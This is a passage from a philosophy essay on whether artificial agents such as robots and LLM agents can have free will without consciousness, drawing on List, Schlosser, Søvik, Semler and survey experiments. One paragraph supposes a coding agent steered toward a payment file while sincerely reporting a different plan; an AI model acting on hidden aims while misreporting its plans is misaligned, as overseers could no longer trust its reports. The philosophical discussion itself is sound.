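But people's answers depend on how the question is asked. When researchers described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, and asked whether anyone there could be fully responsible, 84 per cent of participants said no. When they asked about Bill, a man in that universe who kills his wife and children, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible.

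People may also misunderstand what determinism involves. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, describes a deterministic universe in which Mia has a bagel for breakfast because of how things were just before. People tend to deny that anyone there is responsible, and even that normal human agency is possible there. Determinism doesn't imply this, since Mia's wish for a bagel can be one of the causes. If participants think determinism means that Mia's wishes have no effect on what she does, they are responding to a different idea.

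The delivery robot's intentions made a difference in the forty trials. Someone who hears that a robot "is only following its program" could easily make the same mistake and assume that its intentions make no difference.

### List's case for separating free will from experience

List argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He treats free will as something we can describe from the outside, by asking whether a system chooses and controls what it does, whereas consciousness is how things are for the system itself. A "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that behaves exactly as we do but has no experience, could meet his three conditions for free will. A passive machine that had experiences but never chose or controlled anything would be conscious without having free will.

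He accepts that free will and consciousness may usually occur together in animals. Free will would require consciousness only if acting on beliefs and desires did, and he prefers not to build that requirement into his definitions.

The zombie example will not persuade anyone who shares the second intuition. They will say that the zombie only appears to choose, and that List can call this a choice only because he has already defined choice without experience. This objection seems fair. The example shows that his definition leaves out consciousness, but we need a further argument to show that nothing important is missing.

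It is also unclear whether such a creature could exist. *On the Matter of Robot Minds* discusses nomological behaviourism, the view that the laws of nature guarantee that any robot disposed to behave exactly as a conscious being does would be conscious too. If that is right, there will never be a robot like the one in the thought experiments, which behaves exactly as we do but feels nothing. The view would not help much with current LLM agents, because their behaviour matches ours only in some ways.

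### What consciousness does in an intention

Schlosser's *Dual-System Theory and the Role of Consciousness* provides the kind of argument List needs. Schlosser distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, controlling action and reporting to others. This definition does not directly concern how the state feels.

His argument, applied to the orchard robot's human neighbour, goes roughly like this:

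1. We want to know how conscious beliefs, desires and intentions start and guide action.
2. What a state does in starting and guiding action is its functional role.
3. A feeling can matter too. The neighbour may stop spraying because the sight of a dead bird upsets her. But the feeling affects her action by doing something, such as holding her attention or changing what she is willing to do.
4. So even in her case, what counts in explaining the action is a functional role, and access consciousness is the kind of consciousness that we define by such a role.

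Schlosser allows that a state might have its role *because* of how it feels. A defender of the second intuition could therefore say that only felt distress would make anyone care about birds in the right way. This claim is about which machines engineers can build, and we could test it by seeing whether a system without feelings ever pays the same attention to dead birds. Even if true, it would not show that free will requires feeling by definition.

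Schlosser does think awareness matters, however. Suppose a woman meets a member of some group, and a stereotype gives her, without her noticing, the goal of being rude. She is then rude, and she adjusts what she says to the situation. A goal guided her behaviour, but Schlosser is inclined to say that she was not rude intentionally, because she had no opportunity to endorse the goal or stop it. A cook who absent-mindedly adds spice to a stew is different, because she has done it on purpose many times and could say what she was doing if anyone asked.

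This suggests that, without settling whether an artificial agent has experience, we can also check whether its intention is available to the rest of its reasoning. A coding agent that has written "edit the login file" in its notes can usually report the plan, compare it with new information and drop it. If a pattern inside the network steers the agent toward the payment file while it sincerely reports another plan, the agent is more like the woman with the stereotype. The experiments in which models disowned the word "bread" suggest that models have some access of this kind, but that it is unreliable.

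### A non-conscious robot that is responsible

Most people who separate free will from consciousness are compatibilists, but Atle Ottesen Søvik does it from the libertarian side. In a 2022 article, he argues that a non-conscious robot could be an agent capable of morally responsible behaviour. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Whether a robot is a moral agent depends on what happens inside it. Behaving well is not enough.
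2. An agent acts freely when events in its own mind, such as its having a certain desire, cause its choice without earlier events having made that choice inevitable.
3. Free will of this kind comes in degrees, and so does responsibility.
4. The inner states that do this work need not feel like anything.
5. A robot without phenomenal consciousness can therefore have some degree of free will and responsibility.

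The first step makes the argument more interesting because it shows that Søvik considers more than behaviour. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Schlosser's argument supports that step, since events in a mind cause a choice by what they do. The second step requires more than List does, and a robot with a fully deterministic program might not meet that requirement, however much it felt.

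Semler (2025) also argues that the core capacities for moral agency can exist without consciousness. Her survey of the debate helps distinguish the claim that each morally significant act must be conscious from the claim that a moral agent must be a conscious being. Maureen Sie rejects the first claim but still thinks the second is true. The case of a man who forgets to help his friend move house shows why someone might take this position. He didn't consciously decide to stay away, but his friend can still blame him for not caring enough to remember. However, the man has feelings, so the example doesn't establish whether we should blame a robot that feels nothing for the same lapse.

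### Whether something has to matter to the agent

The case on the other side does not have to rely on what students said. We can put the proposal about caring as an argument:

1. To choose freely, an agent must care how things turn out.
2. To care about something is partly to be able to feel glad or sorry about it.
3. A system without phenomenal consciousness cannot feel glad or sorry.
4. So it cannot choose freely.

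The third premise is hard to deny, but the first two are hard to defend together. The orchard robot's concern for birds leads it to give up a spray, look for another way to protect the fruit and keep checking the hedges for nests. If that is enough for caring, the second premise is false. If caring also requires sorrow, we need a reason to think that a free choice requires sorrow too.

One reason might be that sorrow changes what an agent does. People who feel bad about a mistake are often more careful afterwards. But a robot that became more careful without feeling bad would get the same effect on its later choices. And if sorrow doesn't change what an agent does, it is hard to see how it could give the agent more control.

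A defender can reply that feeling matters because a choice needs a chooser with something at stake, not because feeling is needed for control. On this view, a robot without feelings settles what happens to the birds, but nothing is good or bad *for the robot*. This is a better reply, and it identifies something such a robot would lack.

But a man whose depression has left him unable to feel pleasure or sorrow might still get up every morning to feed his daughter's cat because he promised to. He takes no satisfaction in it and would feel no guilt if he stopped, yet he still seems to be choosing to keep his promise. Nahmias and colleagues could answer that he still has the capacity for such feelings and the illness is only blocking it. Even if he never recovered, though, we would not conclude that feeding the cat had stopped being up to him.

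The man is conscious, since he hears the cat and feels tired. The example therefore counts against the view that free choice requires emotion, but not against the view that it requires some kind of experience. Someone who adopts the second view instead must explain why hearing a cat would determine whether he chooses. The students' answers don't support that view, because sensations hardly affected them.

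It seems better to conclude that an agent can form intentions and act on them without conscious experience. Such an agent would have no stake in the result, which matters a great deal for how we should treat it. We could not wrong it by disappointing it, and a punishment meant to make a wrongdoer suffer would be pointless. Someone could reserve the term "free will" for agents with a stake and still agree with List about everything the robot can do.

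### What survey answers can settle

Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, mention a poll in which 73 per cent of Americans under 45 said they believed in soul mates. They imagine philosophers debating whether soul mates require immaterial souls or are compatible with a purely physical account of human mating. Even if the debate were careful, the poll would not be evidence that anyone has a soul mate.

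Surveys can still show what people mean by a word, which matters for List because he says his conditions capture a commonsense understanding of free will. The research on choice and on forks in the road supports him. The experiments on conscious robots count somewhat against him, since his conditions leave out consciousness, which makes people slightly more willing to say that an agent is free. This evidence is thin, however, because the most careful of these experiments used students at one American university and found a small effect. Nahmias and colleagues reasonably say that a theorist who thinks consciousness is irrelevant should explain why so many people disagree. People may disagree partly because the word "conscious" is ambiguous, and partly because most of us have only met choosers who could feel.

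The students' answers are much weaker evidence about whether any actual machine has free will. The experimenters told half the students that the robots were conscious and the other half that they weren't, but nobody can tell us whether an LLM agent is conscious. We have to rely on signs, and people seem to respond especially to signs of emotion. Nahmias and colleagues point out that the robots in films such as *Blade Runner* don't come across as free until they seem to care what happens to them. But those robots are played by actors following a script, and an LLM can apologise convincingly whether or not it feels anything. If the students' reactions are typical, a company could make its product seem freer by training it to sound sorry, without changing how it forms its intentions or whether it acts on them.
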